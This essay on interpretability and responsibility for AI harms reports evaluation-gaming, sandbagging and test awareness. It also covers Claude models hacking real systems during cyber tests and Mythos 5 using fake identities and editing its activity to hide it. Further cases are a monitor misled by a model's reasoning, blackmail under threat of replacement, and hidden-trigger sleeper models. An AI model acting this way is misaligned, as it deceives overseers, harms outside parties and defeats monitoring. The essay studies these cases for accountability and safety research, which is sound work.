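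Testing a model is easier than examining its mechanism, but foreseeing its behavior this way relies on the model behaving in tests much as it will in use, which is becoming harder to assume. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models before their release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level in a few months.

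In May, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on interviews with 25 experts to describe how oversight could get harder. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) had reported that many of the properties that let people monitor models were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

The 96% figure doesn't prove that the tests were misleading. Tests mislead people when a model is more likely to identify a test than a real task as a possible test, and behaves differently as a result. The model might identify real tasks as possible tests just as often, or it might behave the same way regardless.

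*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a LessWrong post, provides some evidence of the second condition. It describes an experiment that tempted Anthropic's models to cheat on a task. Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of attempts, but the rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line explaining that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. The same line had little effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, peralice calls it very tentative, and the comparison used only one task. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task that had exploitable flaws but wasn't designed as a trap.

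Suppose a model cheats in 7% of cases when it suspects it is being tested and in 34% when it doesn't. If it suspects this in 96% of tests, it will cheat in about 8% of them. If it suspects this in only 10% of real tasks, it will cheat in about 31% of those, and developers who relied on the tests would underestimate the cheating rate almost fourfold. If it suspects this in 96% of real tasks too, it will also cheat in about 8% of them. Developers therefore need to know how often a model suspects a test in real use as well as in the laboratory.

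A model could also hide its capabilities by deliberately doing badly on a test, which is called sandbagging. In 2025, AISI ran an auditing game to evaluate ten methods of detecting it.

Interpretability can make tests more trustworthy. Researchers have used it to suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests, which revealed misbehavior that the ordinary test had missed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tool can detect suspicion that a model doesn't put into words. But reading a model's activations during a test can still miss the mechanism that would make it misbehave, because that mechanism may never become active if the model suspects a test and behaves well as a result. Methods that examine the weights have an advantage, because the weights are the same whether or not the model suspects a test. Shone and Dunlap's comparison of altered models with their originals is one such method,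 although researchers still usually have to run a model on some text to learn what its neurons do.

### The range of prompts

In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters argues that whether interpretability succeeds depends on the range of prompts an explanation has to cover. One test the post proposes uses a small imaginary world with randomly generated rules. The prompt lists recent observations from that world, and the model has to predict the next one. No description of a neuron could mention these rules, because they didn't exist during training. The model has to learn them from the prompt. In such cases, what the model does next depends heavily on information that isn't in its weights.

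A researcher who understood how the model learns from prompts could still make a useful prediction about a kind of behavior, for example that the model will choose whichever observation best fits the pattern so far. But the prediction could fail for the "glitch tokens" that the post also lists, which are rare pieces of text that provoke bizarre responses.

How hard it is to foresee a network's behavior depends on both the network and the prompts, so the argument goes too far if it means that only the range of prompts matters. Two programs can accept exactly the same inputs, such as any text, and still differ in how predictable they are. If one counts the letters, its output is easy to foresee. If the other calculates a cryptographic hash, a scrambled number that changes completely if someone changes a single letter, its output is practically impossible to foresee without running the program.

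A model can be given any prompt, so the facts about its mechanism that most reliably provide foresight are those that hold for every input, like the size of the chip's registers. Developers know a few such facts about frontier models. For example, a language model can't take account of text beyond the amount it can read at once. But this follows from the architecture that the developers chose, so they didn't need interpretability to discover it. They know no comparable fact that rules out the behavior they most want to prevent, such as deceiving users. The fourth premise is therefore much more plausible for foresight of particular tendencies that researchers know how to look for than for foresight in general.

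People can also make a system's behavior easier to foresee by narrowing the range of its inputs. Herbert's hiring system reads only job applications, and his company could test it on thousands of old ones. These tests wouldn't cover every possible input, since an applicant could hide instructions to the system in a résumé, but they would cover far more of them than anyone could for a public chatbot.

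Whoever decides where to use a system also decides how much of its behavior people can foresee. If the company tests its system on applications for sales jobs and then uses it to fill senior posts, it can no longer foresee the system's behavior as well as it could before. A developer takes a similar risk by releasing a model because it passed its tests, after learning that the model had identified nearly all of them as likely tests. If the model then does something that those tests should have ruled out, the developer can hardly use the results as an excuse.

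## Explaining an action after it has happened

Explaining something a model has already done should be easier than foreseeing what it will do. Investigators know which input the model received, so they don't have to consider every possible one, and anyone with the weights can recalculate the model's activations. The fourth premise, that an account of a model's mechanism yields the knowledge responsibility requires, is therefore more likely to be true for grounds than for foresight. But an explanation that comes after a harm can't be used to prevent it.

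### What a late explanation can change

The tracing condition requires understanding that people could have had when they decided to release or use the system. In the drunk-driving case, a blood test after the crash can show how much the driver drank, but it can't change what the driver knew in the bar.

Suppose that a year after April's rejection, researchers discover that the hiring system counted her college against her. If Herbert had no way of knowing this at the time, reading their report doesn't make him blameworthy for discriminating.

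The report can still show what the company could have known. If the researchers found the problem by changing the college on a few old applications, the company could have done the same before it bought the system, and its ignorance is hard to excuse. Its ignorance is easier to excuse if the researchers needed a method that nobody had invented at the time. The report also lets Herbert and the company give April a true answer when she asks what happened. And any company that installs the same system afterward can't say it had no warning.

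A cause is easier to find once people know there is something to look for, so after a harm they can easily overestimate what was knowable beforehand. The fair test is whether a reasonable search would have found the problem before anyone knew about the harm.

### Reading what a model does not write

Investigators usually begin with a model's written reasoning, but this can leave out a lot. In April 2026, Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reported that in about 29% of one model's behavioral test transcripts, interpretability tools had detected a suspicion of being tested that the model had not written down.

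Anthropic introduced another such tool, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). The lens looks for concepts that a model is in a position to put into words, even if it never does. It works on the residual stream. If researchers slightly change a token's numbers there partway through the model, the numbers in the final layer also change, both for that token and for later ones. A Jacobian is a table of all these effects. The researchers calculated it for many tokens in 1,000 prompts and took the average:

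J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Here h is the list of numbers at the layer under study, and h_final is the list at the final layer, for the same token or a later one. To read a new activation, the researchers multiply it by J and then apply the model's last step, which turns the final numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to say now or later.

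Averaging across prompts separates general tendencies from effects specific to one prompt. Suppose a small push in one direction raises the score for "spider" by 3 in one prompt and by 0 in two others, while a push in a second direction raises it by 2 in all three. The averages are 1 and 2. The second direction has the same effect in every prompt, so it is the better candidate for a representation of spiders that the model can put into words in any context.

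The researchers tested the lens by changing the directions it identified inside the model. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps on 50 two-step questions produced the answer that fit the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in a smaller model. Swapping the intermediate concept also took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer, which suggests that the direction for "ant" didn't simply encode the answer 6.

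Two other experiments show how the lens could mislead an investigator. When the model read a passage in Spanish, the word "Spanish" appeared in the lens whether the model had to name a famous author in that language or just continue the text. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. A concept can appear in the lens, then, without influencing what the model does. In the other experiment, the model acted on information that the lens didn't show. It broke lines of text at about the right length, which requires tracking the number of characters, but no numbers appeared in the lens.

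The lens has other limits. Its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and in the last few they mainly show the next word. It can name only concepts that fit in a single token, and the part of the activations it describes never accounted for more than 10% of their variation. Investigators should therefore use a swap to test any word they find in the lens before relying on it, and the absence of a word proves little. People outside Anthropic can try the method on open models, as the online explainer *J-Space* does with a small example.

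An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to take in another model's activations and answer questions about them, such as whether that model suspects it is being tested. Investigators can ask it directly about whatever worries them. But it may give a plausible answer even when the activations don't contain one, so investigators should also ask the same question about activations from unrelated text and see whether the answer changes.

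### Four break-ins

Anthropic's interpretability team has put off longer-term research partly to investigate incidents in which models attack real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, investigates four such incidents, in which Claude models broke into real outside systems while taking tests of their hacking skills. Their task was to find a piece of information hidden on a fictional target. The instructions said that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it to them.

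In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious code that ran on 15 outside systems, then got into a real security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, and deleted a user's account. An internal research model broke into an unrelated party's system, then stopped when it recognized a real company's name. The remaining incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and the investigators examined it in less depth.

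In July, Anthropic said these were closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe their targets were part of a simulation. By September, it had decided it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models wrote.

To learn more about Mythos 5's apparent beliefs, the investigators replayed its transcript up to a chosen point, inserted a question and recorded the answer. They asked whether the systems it was dealing with were real and whether it might be causing real harm. Soon after the model had settled on its plan to publish the code, as many as 88% of its answers acknowledged a possible effect on the real world. Within 200 actions, that share had fallen to about 15%. The model acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when it was told that the reply would stay private, and in 13% otherwise. When it admitted some chance of harm and the investigators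 asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%.

The investigators also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time. The copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly identified it as real about 1% of the time. Mythos 5 could recognize the evidence, but during its task it explained nearly all of it away or ignored the question of whether the systems were real.

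They then edited the transcript and let the model continue from there. At the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, stronger evidence that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which it mentioned that it might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of runs either way. Only an unmistakable statement that the target was on the public internet stopped it from carrying out the original plan, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of runs.

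Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, meaning that it was willing to cause harm to complete its task. The other models had done similar things with different justifications. Opus 4.7 usually said that the company was real but that it had permission to attack. When the investigators asked who had given permission, it always conceded that nobody had. Evidence that the company was real made almost no difference to Opus 4.7's behavior, but a notice forbidding access cut the share of runs in which it touched the company's system from about 69% to 23%. The research model had at least tested whether the internet was real, but it misread the results.

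These differences provide useful knowledge of grounds. Clearer notices about permission would probably have helped with Opus 4.7, but someone who assumed Mythos 5 had the same problem might have chosen the wrong remedy.

### What the internal evidence added

The investigators used the natural language autoencoder and the template lens, but not the Jacobian lens or activation oracles. The autoencoder, developed by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, describes activations in ordinary language. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a particular word.

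Mythos 5 explicitly described its surroundings as simulated 234 times. In 44 of these cases (19%), the autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the surroundings were real, although the nearby text expressed no such doubt. The template lens found signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of the tokens in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar text. The autoencoder also described 4% of the model's reassuring answers as rationalizations. Anthropic points out that this may mean very little, since a model writing an argument for continuing is, in a plain sense, "building a justification for continuing".

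Anthropic says these results are inconclusive on their own and *weakly* suggest a mismatch between what the model wrote and its internal state, which seems about right. The 19% figure would be more informative if we knew how often the autoencoder wrongly calls things real when the model has no doubts. For the research model, the investigators did check for false alarms. They found signs of rationalization in 10 of 210 answers where the model carried on, and no reliable signs in answers where it stopped. But at that rate, a group of 15 answers would have about an even chance of containing no signs, so the check is weak evidence unless the comparison group was much larger.

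Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence or evade oversight in the four incidents, and no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading. The claim about concealment is easier to support, because deleting a log or disguising an action would usually leave a trace in the transcript. Whether the model knowingly misled depends on its internal state, and the evidence about that is weak. Its private answers were more candid, which is at least a reason to doubt that it was unaware.

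The investigators trusted the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions most, because researchers have more experience with these kinds of evidence. They were less sure of the edited replays and the internal evidence, but the replays showed the most about what the models' actions depended on, and running them doesn't require access to a model's activations. Neither internal tool traced the steps from the model's reading of the evidence to its decision to go on. The assessment therefore gives us a fair amount of knowledge of grounds, but very little of it comes from a mechanistic explanation.

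### The incident at the AI Security Institute

Mythos 5 was also involved in an incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models and deliberately gave them internet access. In 10 runs, an agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorized actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2.

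In the worst incident, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who had to approve it. The volunteer refused. The Record noted that this agent mainly deceived people, whereas the earlier incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI involved attacks on computer systems. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. So Anthropic's finding of no concealment holds for the four incidents it examined, but not for Mythos 5 in general.

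In August, the institute said it could not be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real. The institute and Anthropic then investigated separately and published their results on the same day in October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counted nine of 43 runs in which Mythos 5's unauthorized actions affected real people and organizations. The company called the use of false identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

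The institute's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in a simulation. Mythos 5 often argued on weak grounds that the people it targeted were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. This agrees with Anthropic's finding that the model could acknowledge possible harm without changing course. The institute's researchers found similar behaviour in other companies' models, though less often.

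XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two investigations disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Their training may have improved, or they may have been better at detecting tests. Anyone deciding whether to release a newer model needs to know which explanation is right, and explaining what Mythos 5 did in July doesn't settle that.

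### Reasons for doubt

Anthropic was investigating itself in this assessment, which is an obvious concern. It chose the questions, owned the models and often used AI systems to classify the results. It also has an interest in finding that the problem is fixable, so its conclusion that current training methods can probably address these failures deserves more scrutiny than its admissions of error. But Anthropic used the assessment to withdraw a more comfortable explanation it had given in July, and the institute's separate work supports the main finding about biased reasoning. Anthropic also published the Mythos 5 transcript and agreed to give METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, wide access to transcripts and staff. Readers of the transcript can check what the model wrote but not its activations, and who should have access to those is a separate question.

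A description of what the model "thought" may also be wrong. The tools can produce false details, the wording of a question affected the model's answers, and Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. Investigators can avoid part of this problem by testing what would have changed the action. If notices about permission stop Opus 4.7 and evidence that the company is real doesn't, then its behavior depended on the notices, whether or not the model has beliefs. Investigators could also run this kind of test inside the model by swapping a representation of "simulated" for one of "real", as the researchers did with "spider" and "ant". The result would be much stronger evidence than a description of the activations alone.

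It is harder to know how far one case generalizes. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes Anthropic's July warning that the incidents were isolated and "not part of a controlled, experimental comparison". The research model stopped its attack after recognizing that the target was a real company, which looked like good judgment. But when the investigators replayed the transcript from that point, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. Someone who explained only the first run could have wrongly concluded that the model would reliably stop.

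### Answering for the past and the next release

Much of what allowed these incidents had nothing to do with the models' internal workings. Somebody could have checked whether Anthropic's test environments were connected to the internet. The AI Security Institute had judged open access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits that it didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough as models became more capable. People can be to blame for failures like these even if nobody can explain the models' activations.

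It is less clear what Anthropic could have known about Mythos 5. It had seen milder forms of recklessness and biased reasoning in its models before. It had also trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early exercises meant to teach the model to accept failure and respect limits. The version without the exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, but within the usual variation, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version and now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake made with imperfect information. The test results were a faint warning at most, partly because no test combined an impossible hacking task with mixed signs of whether the environment was real. It is fair to ask whether the company should have thought of such a test, but we can't answer that by describing the model's activations.

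The explanation is more useful to the people affected. The company that Opus 4.7 attacked can learn that the model mistook it for a fictional company with nearly the same name and never checked whether it had permission. Coeckelbergh and Kiener think people owe this kind of answer to those they harm, and Anthropic couldn't have given it without knowing the model's grounds for acting. It can be a good answer even if nobody could have given it before the attack.

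Anthropic has since added tests based on the incidents. In a simulated version of the hacking task, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates may be too high, because the testing software is designed to provoke bad behavior and the models were right when they concluded that the environment was simulated. But the rates are high enough that a developer could no longer call a similar attack by one of the newer models unforeseeable.

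The same is true of the safeguards. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts after the fact, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When the investigators gave it the actions without the reasoning, it flagged about half. A developer that now relies on such a monitor without testing it against this kind of reasoning is knowingly taking a risk.

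## Mechanisms or reasons: the right level of explanation

When a colleague does something surprising, people ask what they were trying to do and what they thought was going on, not what their neurons were doing. Similarly, the investigators of the 2026 break-ins explained Claude Opus 4.7's attack mainly by saying that it treated the attack as permitted, without tracing a circuit. If explanations like this are enough for responsibility, people may not need to know about mechanisms at all.

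### Three ways to predict a chess computer

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three strategies, or "stances", for predicting what something will do, and Zerilli applies them to machine learning in *Explaining machine learning decisions*. The *physical stance* relies on the laws of physics and on what the thing is made of. It works for everything, but for a chess computer it would mean calculating how electrons flow through the machine after someone presses a key. The *design stance* relies on what each part does, regardless of its material. To predict what a chainsaw will do this way, a diagram of its moving parts is more useful than a physics textbook. For the chess computer, it would mean following the program's code line by line.

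The *intentional stance* treats a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. On this stance, the chess computer wants to win and knows the rules and where the pieces are. If it has 20 or 30 legal moves, a good player can rank them and expect it to choose one of the best four or so, without knowing anything about its code. Dennett holds that anything whose behavior can be reliably predicted this way has beliefs and desires. They are patterns in its behavior and need not match separate parts inside it.

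Mechanistic interpretability mostly belongs to the design stance, since it describes what the parts of a trained network do and leaves out the hardware. But unlike the programmers who wrote the chess program, researchers have to discover what these parts are for. They also borrow from the intentional stance when they say, for example, that a feature represents Texas. Williams and colleagues distinguish a representation's *vehicle*, the pattern inside the network, from its *content*, what the pattern stands for. Researchers who have measured the vehicle exactly still need an argument for what it represents.

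Mechanistic interpretability doesn't have to work at the lowest level. Hendrycks and Hiscott have called the field reductionist, but Williams and colleagues reply that mechanisms exist at many levels and that the lower ones are no more real than the higher ones.

### The case for reasons

A restaurant owner tells the cook to use up some fish that smells bad, and a customer falls ill. The owner is to blame, even if they know no neuroscience. It is enough that they knew the cook would follow the instruction and that bad fish can make people ill.

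Moral judgments are also about reasons. Zerilli imagines a town council that bans tall buildings. The council could scan its members' brains as they prepare to vote, but residents would learn much more from the two or three considerations that persuaded the majority, such as protecting a park. Similarly, April can't dispute a list of activations, but if the hiring system treated a gap in her career as a sign that she would soon leave, she can explain the gap.

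Zerilli argues that machines that now do jobs people used to do, such as assessing prisoners for parole, should by default meet the standards we set for people in those jobs. We accept a parole officer's reasons without seeing inside the officer's brain, which is at least as hard to understand as a neural network. Zerilli concludes that an explanation of a machine's decision is often good enough if it is short and predicts the machine's outputs much better than chance.

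The second requirement helps to rule out explanations that merely sound good. Suppose someone says that a parole system "believes" that prisoners are high risk if they have many past offenses, or if they are over 21 and their offense rates above 8 out of 10 for seriousness, and that well-behaved prisoners are low risk. An observer can then predict that it will rate a well-behaved 18-year-old as low risk after a first offense of seriousness 7. If such predictions keep coming true, the explanation is probably roughly correct. If the system also "believes" that having a sibling convicted of picketing makes someone dangerous, a prisoner can challenge its decision without understanding any of its weights.

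Zerilli accepts that people sometimes need a deeper explanation, for example to fix or improve a system. They may also know a system's reason without knowing how to interpret it. One medical system associated asthma with *better* recovery from pneumonia, probably because hospitals treat asthma patients more aggressively. A mechanistic account of the network might not have helped much, because the missing fact was how hospitals treat these patients.

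### Where the comparison with people fails

Employers don't need to know much about what goes on in their employees' heads, partly because employees are responsible for their own actions. If a restaurant's cook poisons a customer out of spite, the cook is to blame. A model can't be blamed in this way, so if its developer can plead ignorance too, there may be nobody left to blame. This is a reason to expect a developer to understand its model better than a restaurant owner understands the cook.

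Zerilli also assumes that the machine has no hidden motives, because such systems "are not sophisticated enough to harbour deceptive motivations". That assumption was reasonable for the systems Zerilli had in mind, which learn from labeled examples to make one kind of prediction. But it isn't a safe assumption about today's agents, as Claude Mythos 5's fake identities at the AI Security Institute showed.

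The intentional stance is also least helpful when a system behaves irrationally, because it predicts what a rational agent would do. Suppose a chess program considers only the next eight moves. Someone who knows this can set a trap that closes on the ninth, but someone who knows only that the program wants to win will expect it to avoid the trap.

Observers can also invent reasons, even when their explanations predict a system's behavior well. Zerilli allows an explanation to be a simplification that doesn't match the system's internal processing, as long as it predicts well. For example, a parole system might use prisoners' ages and criminal records, which are correlated with race, without using race itself. An explanation that cites race would then be somewhat misleading, but Zerilli considers it valuable if it predicts the scores. It would warn people that something was wrong, but deleting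 race from the data would change nothing, because the system never used it.

### Two polite models

Suppose a debt helpline is choosing between two models, A and B. Both are polite in all 10,000 test conversations, but B has a hidden trigger that makes it abusive if a caller mentions a particular small bank. Only one caller in a million mentions this bank, so there was only about a 1% chance of it coming up in the tests. If the helpline takes ten million calls a year, B will abuse about ten callers a year.

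After the tests, anyone who takes the intentional stance will say that both models want to be polite. That description is true of A, and it predicts nearly everything B does.

A defender of the intentional stance can say that the test results were too little evidence, because what a system wants depends on everything it would do, including in situations that haven't come up. On this view, B wanted all along to be polite to everyone except that bank's customers. I think this is a good defense of Dennett's theory, but it doesn't solve the helpline's problem, since the helpline can't correct its view of B until somebody sets off the trigger or finds it some other way.

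A human employee might also have a secret grudge against the bank, and employers don't scan applicants' brains to find out. If the helpline had checked the employee's references and listened to some calls, few people would blame it for the employee's first outburst. By the same standard, a helpline that tested B carefully and had no reason to suspect a trigger may be blameless. But it has more reason to look inside a model than inside a person, because looking is possible, every copy of the model has the same trigger, and someone may have planted it on purpose.

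But looking inside B might not reveal the trigger. Shone and Dunlap's auditor had the original models for comparison. If the helpline's researchers have only B and never run it on text that mentions the bank, the relevant neurons may never become active.

A mechanistic difference can also be harmless. A model C might always be polite but produce its answers through different circuits from A's. Researchers who compare the models will find that both B and C differ from A. To know which difference matters, they have to discover that something in B leads to *abuse*, which describes what the words mean to a caller. Researchers could discover B's unexpected route to an answer by studying its mechanism, but they would still need the vocabulary of reasons and actions to say what is wrong with it.

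### Mechanisms as evidence of beliefs and goals

A middle position is to explain models by their beliefs and goals, but to use their mechanisms as evidence of what those are. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, traces the idea to a 1970s debate between Donald Davidson and David Lewis. Davidson asked how someone could work out a person's beliefs and desires from behavior alone, while Lewis asked how to work out a person's beliefs, desires and meanings from all the physical facts about them. Chalmers groups Dennett with Davidson. Nobody will ever know every physical fact about a person, but developers have all of a model's weights and activations, so something like Lewis's task is practical for AI.

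Beliefs and desires are *propositional attitudes*, attitudes toward something that can be true or false, such as the claim that it is raining. Chalmers argues that finding the concepts in a model is not enough to identify its attitudes. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even knowing the whole proposition would not show whether the model believes it or has it as a goal. A lending system that believes a group is often refused loans is very different from one that aims to refuse them.

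Much as in Jacqueline Harding's tests, Chalmers determines what a pattern of activity represents by the *information* it carries and its *use*, meaning what it leads the system to do. Researchers who trained a network to play the board game Othello found evidence of both. They could tell from its activations whether a particular square held a black tile. When they changed the activations to indicate a white tile, the network chose moves that suited the altered board. This is much better evidence that the network represents the board than a correlation between activations and tiles would be on its own.

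Chalmers sets the field the goal of *thought logging*, a running record of a model's attitudes. A chess program's log might list the goal of winning, then 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move. *Reason logging* would add which attitudes led to which, and *mechanism logging* would identify the parts of the network responsible. A log for Herbert's system might show that it judged April to have a two-year career gap, took this as a sign that she would leave early, and so ranked her lower. Such a log would provide the kind of reason explanation that Baum and colleagues wanted, with evidence that the reasons were the system's own.

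### Why nobody can write the log yet

No log of attitudes could be complete, because anyone who believes that Paris is in France arguably also believes that either Paris is in France or the moon is made of cheese, and so on without end. A log would have to include only the attitudes that are active or important at the time.

Existing methods each provide part of the explanation needed. In *causal tracing*, researchers disrupt a model's processing of a phrase such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", then restore its activations in one place at a time to see where this brings back the answer "Paris". By altering the model at the place they found, researchers got it to answer "Rome" instead, and to advise people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But the altered model did not name the Eiffel Tower when asked to complete "Rome has a tower called", so the researchers seem to have changed something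 narrower than a belief. The method also handles only one fact at a time, which researchers have to choose in advance.

Researchers have to train probes like those in the Othello study on examples for which they already know the truth. Such examples are easy to get for a board game but hard to get for most of what people discuss with a chatbot. Sparse autoencoders can find things nobody was looking for, but they mainly find concepts rather than complete statements, and the Jacobian lens lists only single words. A model's written reasoning consists of whole sentences, but it can be false and leaves a lot out.

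A model's goals are especially difficult to verify. Researchers can check what a network represents about an Othello board against the board itself, but they have no independent record of what a model is trying to achieve. Yet people worried about deception most want to know the model's goals.

Another obstacle is that we have no complete theory of what makes an internal state a belief about one thing rather than another. On many theories this depends partly on the system's surroundings, so a model's activations alone may not determine what its beliefs are about. Some people also deny that a machine without a mind can believe anything. Chalmers avoids this dispute by using broader notions of representation and goals, which apply even to a thermostat that represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70. Representations and goals in this sense are enough to explain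 what a system does, so people who answer for a model don't have to decide first whether it has a mind.

Chalmers expects the work to take decades. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' natural language autoencoders have since come closer to producing a log, though their descriptions can be wrong.

### Desperation in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, used mechanisms to test an explanation that anyone might give of a person, namely that desperation leads to bad behavior. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write about 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. They recorded the model's activations as it processed the stories, and calculated a direction for each emotion:

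v = m − m̄

Here m is the average activation for stories about that emotion, and m̄ is the average across all emotions. The researchers then removed patterns that also appeared in emotionally neutral text.

These directions responded to more than emotional words. In a message from a user who had taken Tylenol for back pain, changing only the dose from safe to dangerous changed how active the directions were. In a similar message, the "terrified" direction became more active at the dangerous dose, even though the user said they felt great.

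The researchers next gave the model a test in which it handles a company's email. It learns that it will soon be replaced, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without interference, it blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Pushing its activations along the direction for "desperate" by 5% of their typical size raised the rate to 72%, and an equal push toward "calm" lowered it to 0%. The researchers had to use an earlier version of the model because the finished one so often suspected it was being tested that it didn't blackmail anyone.

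They found a similar effect on programming tasks that the model could not complete honestly. The rate of cheating rose from about 5% to about 70% as they moved from a strong push away from "desperate" to an equally strong push toward it. In one example, the model cheated after a push toward "desperate" but wrote nothing that sounded desperate, so someone who relied on its written reasoning would have missed this influence.

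These experiments measured what happens when researchers strengthen or weaken a representation. We have to infer that desperation also causes blackmail when nobody interferes. The inference has some support, because the "desperate" representation was more active in versions of the scenario that led to more blackmail, and steering the model away from it reduced the blackmail rate to 0%. But there were only six versions, and steering away from "desperate" may do more than remove desperation.

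Saying that the model *was* desperate would be a further claim. The same direction became active when the model read the executive's panicked email about the affair, so the direction can represent someone else's desperation. Sofroniew and colleagues found no convincing sign that the model's own character had a lasting emotional state. They say the model has "functional emotions", which affect its behavior somewhat as emotions affect a person's, but stress that this doesn't mean it feels anything.

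The study still gives developers better reason to expect cheating when they set a model an impossible task and keep telling it that it has failed. But people's intuitions about emotions were not always a reliable guide. Pushing the model toward either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, and pushing it strongly toward "angry" led it to reveal the affair to the whole company instead of threatening to.

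### The Assistant as a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) suggest in *The Persona Selection Model* that ideas about human psychology work on a language model because the model learned to imitate people. To predict text written by and about humans, it has to represent what many different characters believe and want. Later training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character.

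The theory suggests asking what sort of person would give the answers that developers reward. This could explain emergent misalignment, since a model trained to add security flaws that nobody asked for may learn that the Assistant is a malicious character. When the user in the training examples asks for insecure code, writing it is merely helpful, and the model doesn't become more broadly malicious. The theory explains both results well, but researchers already had them when Marks and colleagues wrote, so the results support the theory less than a successful new prediction would.

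In their own test, Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user about to flip a coin to choose between a simple dice problem (heads) and calculating how to poison a city's water (tails). The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variations, it generally favored the side assigned to the task it preferred, while the same model before its later training usually gave each side about an even chance.

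This could mean that the Assistant's preferences leak into text the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing, or that the underlying network has acquired preferences of its own and the Assistant is only a mask. Marks and colleagues do not think the evidence settles how much of a model's behavior its character explains.

They use an example to show how much this could matter. Suppose developers train a model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might play a character, Alice, who knows the results and lies. Or it might switch, for these questions only, to another character, Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. The answers would be the same, but Bob isn't lying, so in the second case an auditor looking for a lying character would find nothing, even though the system as a whole would still mislead its users.

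Marks and colleagues consider the possibility that a model is in effect writing a story in which the Assistant is an unwitting sleeper agent. The helpline's model B could work this way, with the Assistant sincerely wanting to be polite until the trigger appears. Even a perfect log of the Assistant's beliefs and goals would then contain no warning, so a log would have to cover the whole network and not only the Assistant character.

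### Which level serves which kind of knowledge

The intentional stance is usually best for *foresight* in familiar conditions, because it takes little effort and people already know how to use it. The helpline can predict how its model will handle almost every call without studying a circuit. The stance is much less reliable in rare conditions, or for a model that behaves differently when it detects signs of a test.

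The design stance is better for finding where a description in terms of goals will fail, because that requires knowing how far ahead the chess program looks, or what triggers B. Tests can sometimes reveal this too, and they are often easier to carry out than a mechanistic study.

Explaining *grounds* requires both levels of explanation. Herbert and April need the grounds stated as reasons, but a plausible reason may not be the one that made the difference. Changing the input can often settle this, as it did for Opus 4.7. Mechanistic evidence becomes important when two explanations predict the same outputs, as with Alice and Bob, or when an influence doesn't appear in what the model writes.

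*Moral significance* belongs to the level of reasons, since a weight of 0.3 is not unjust until someone knows that it counts against applicants because of their race. But even a thought log could show Herbert only that the system counted April's race against her, not why that was wrong.

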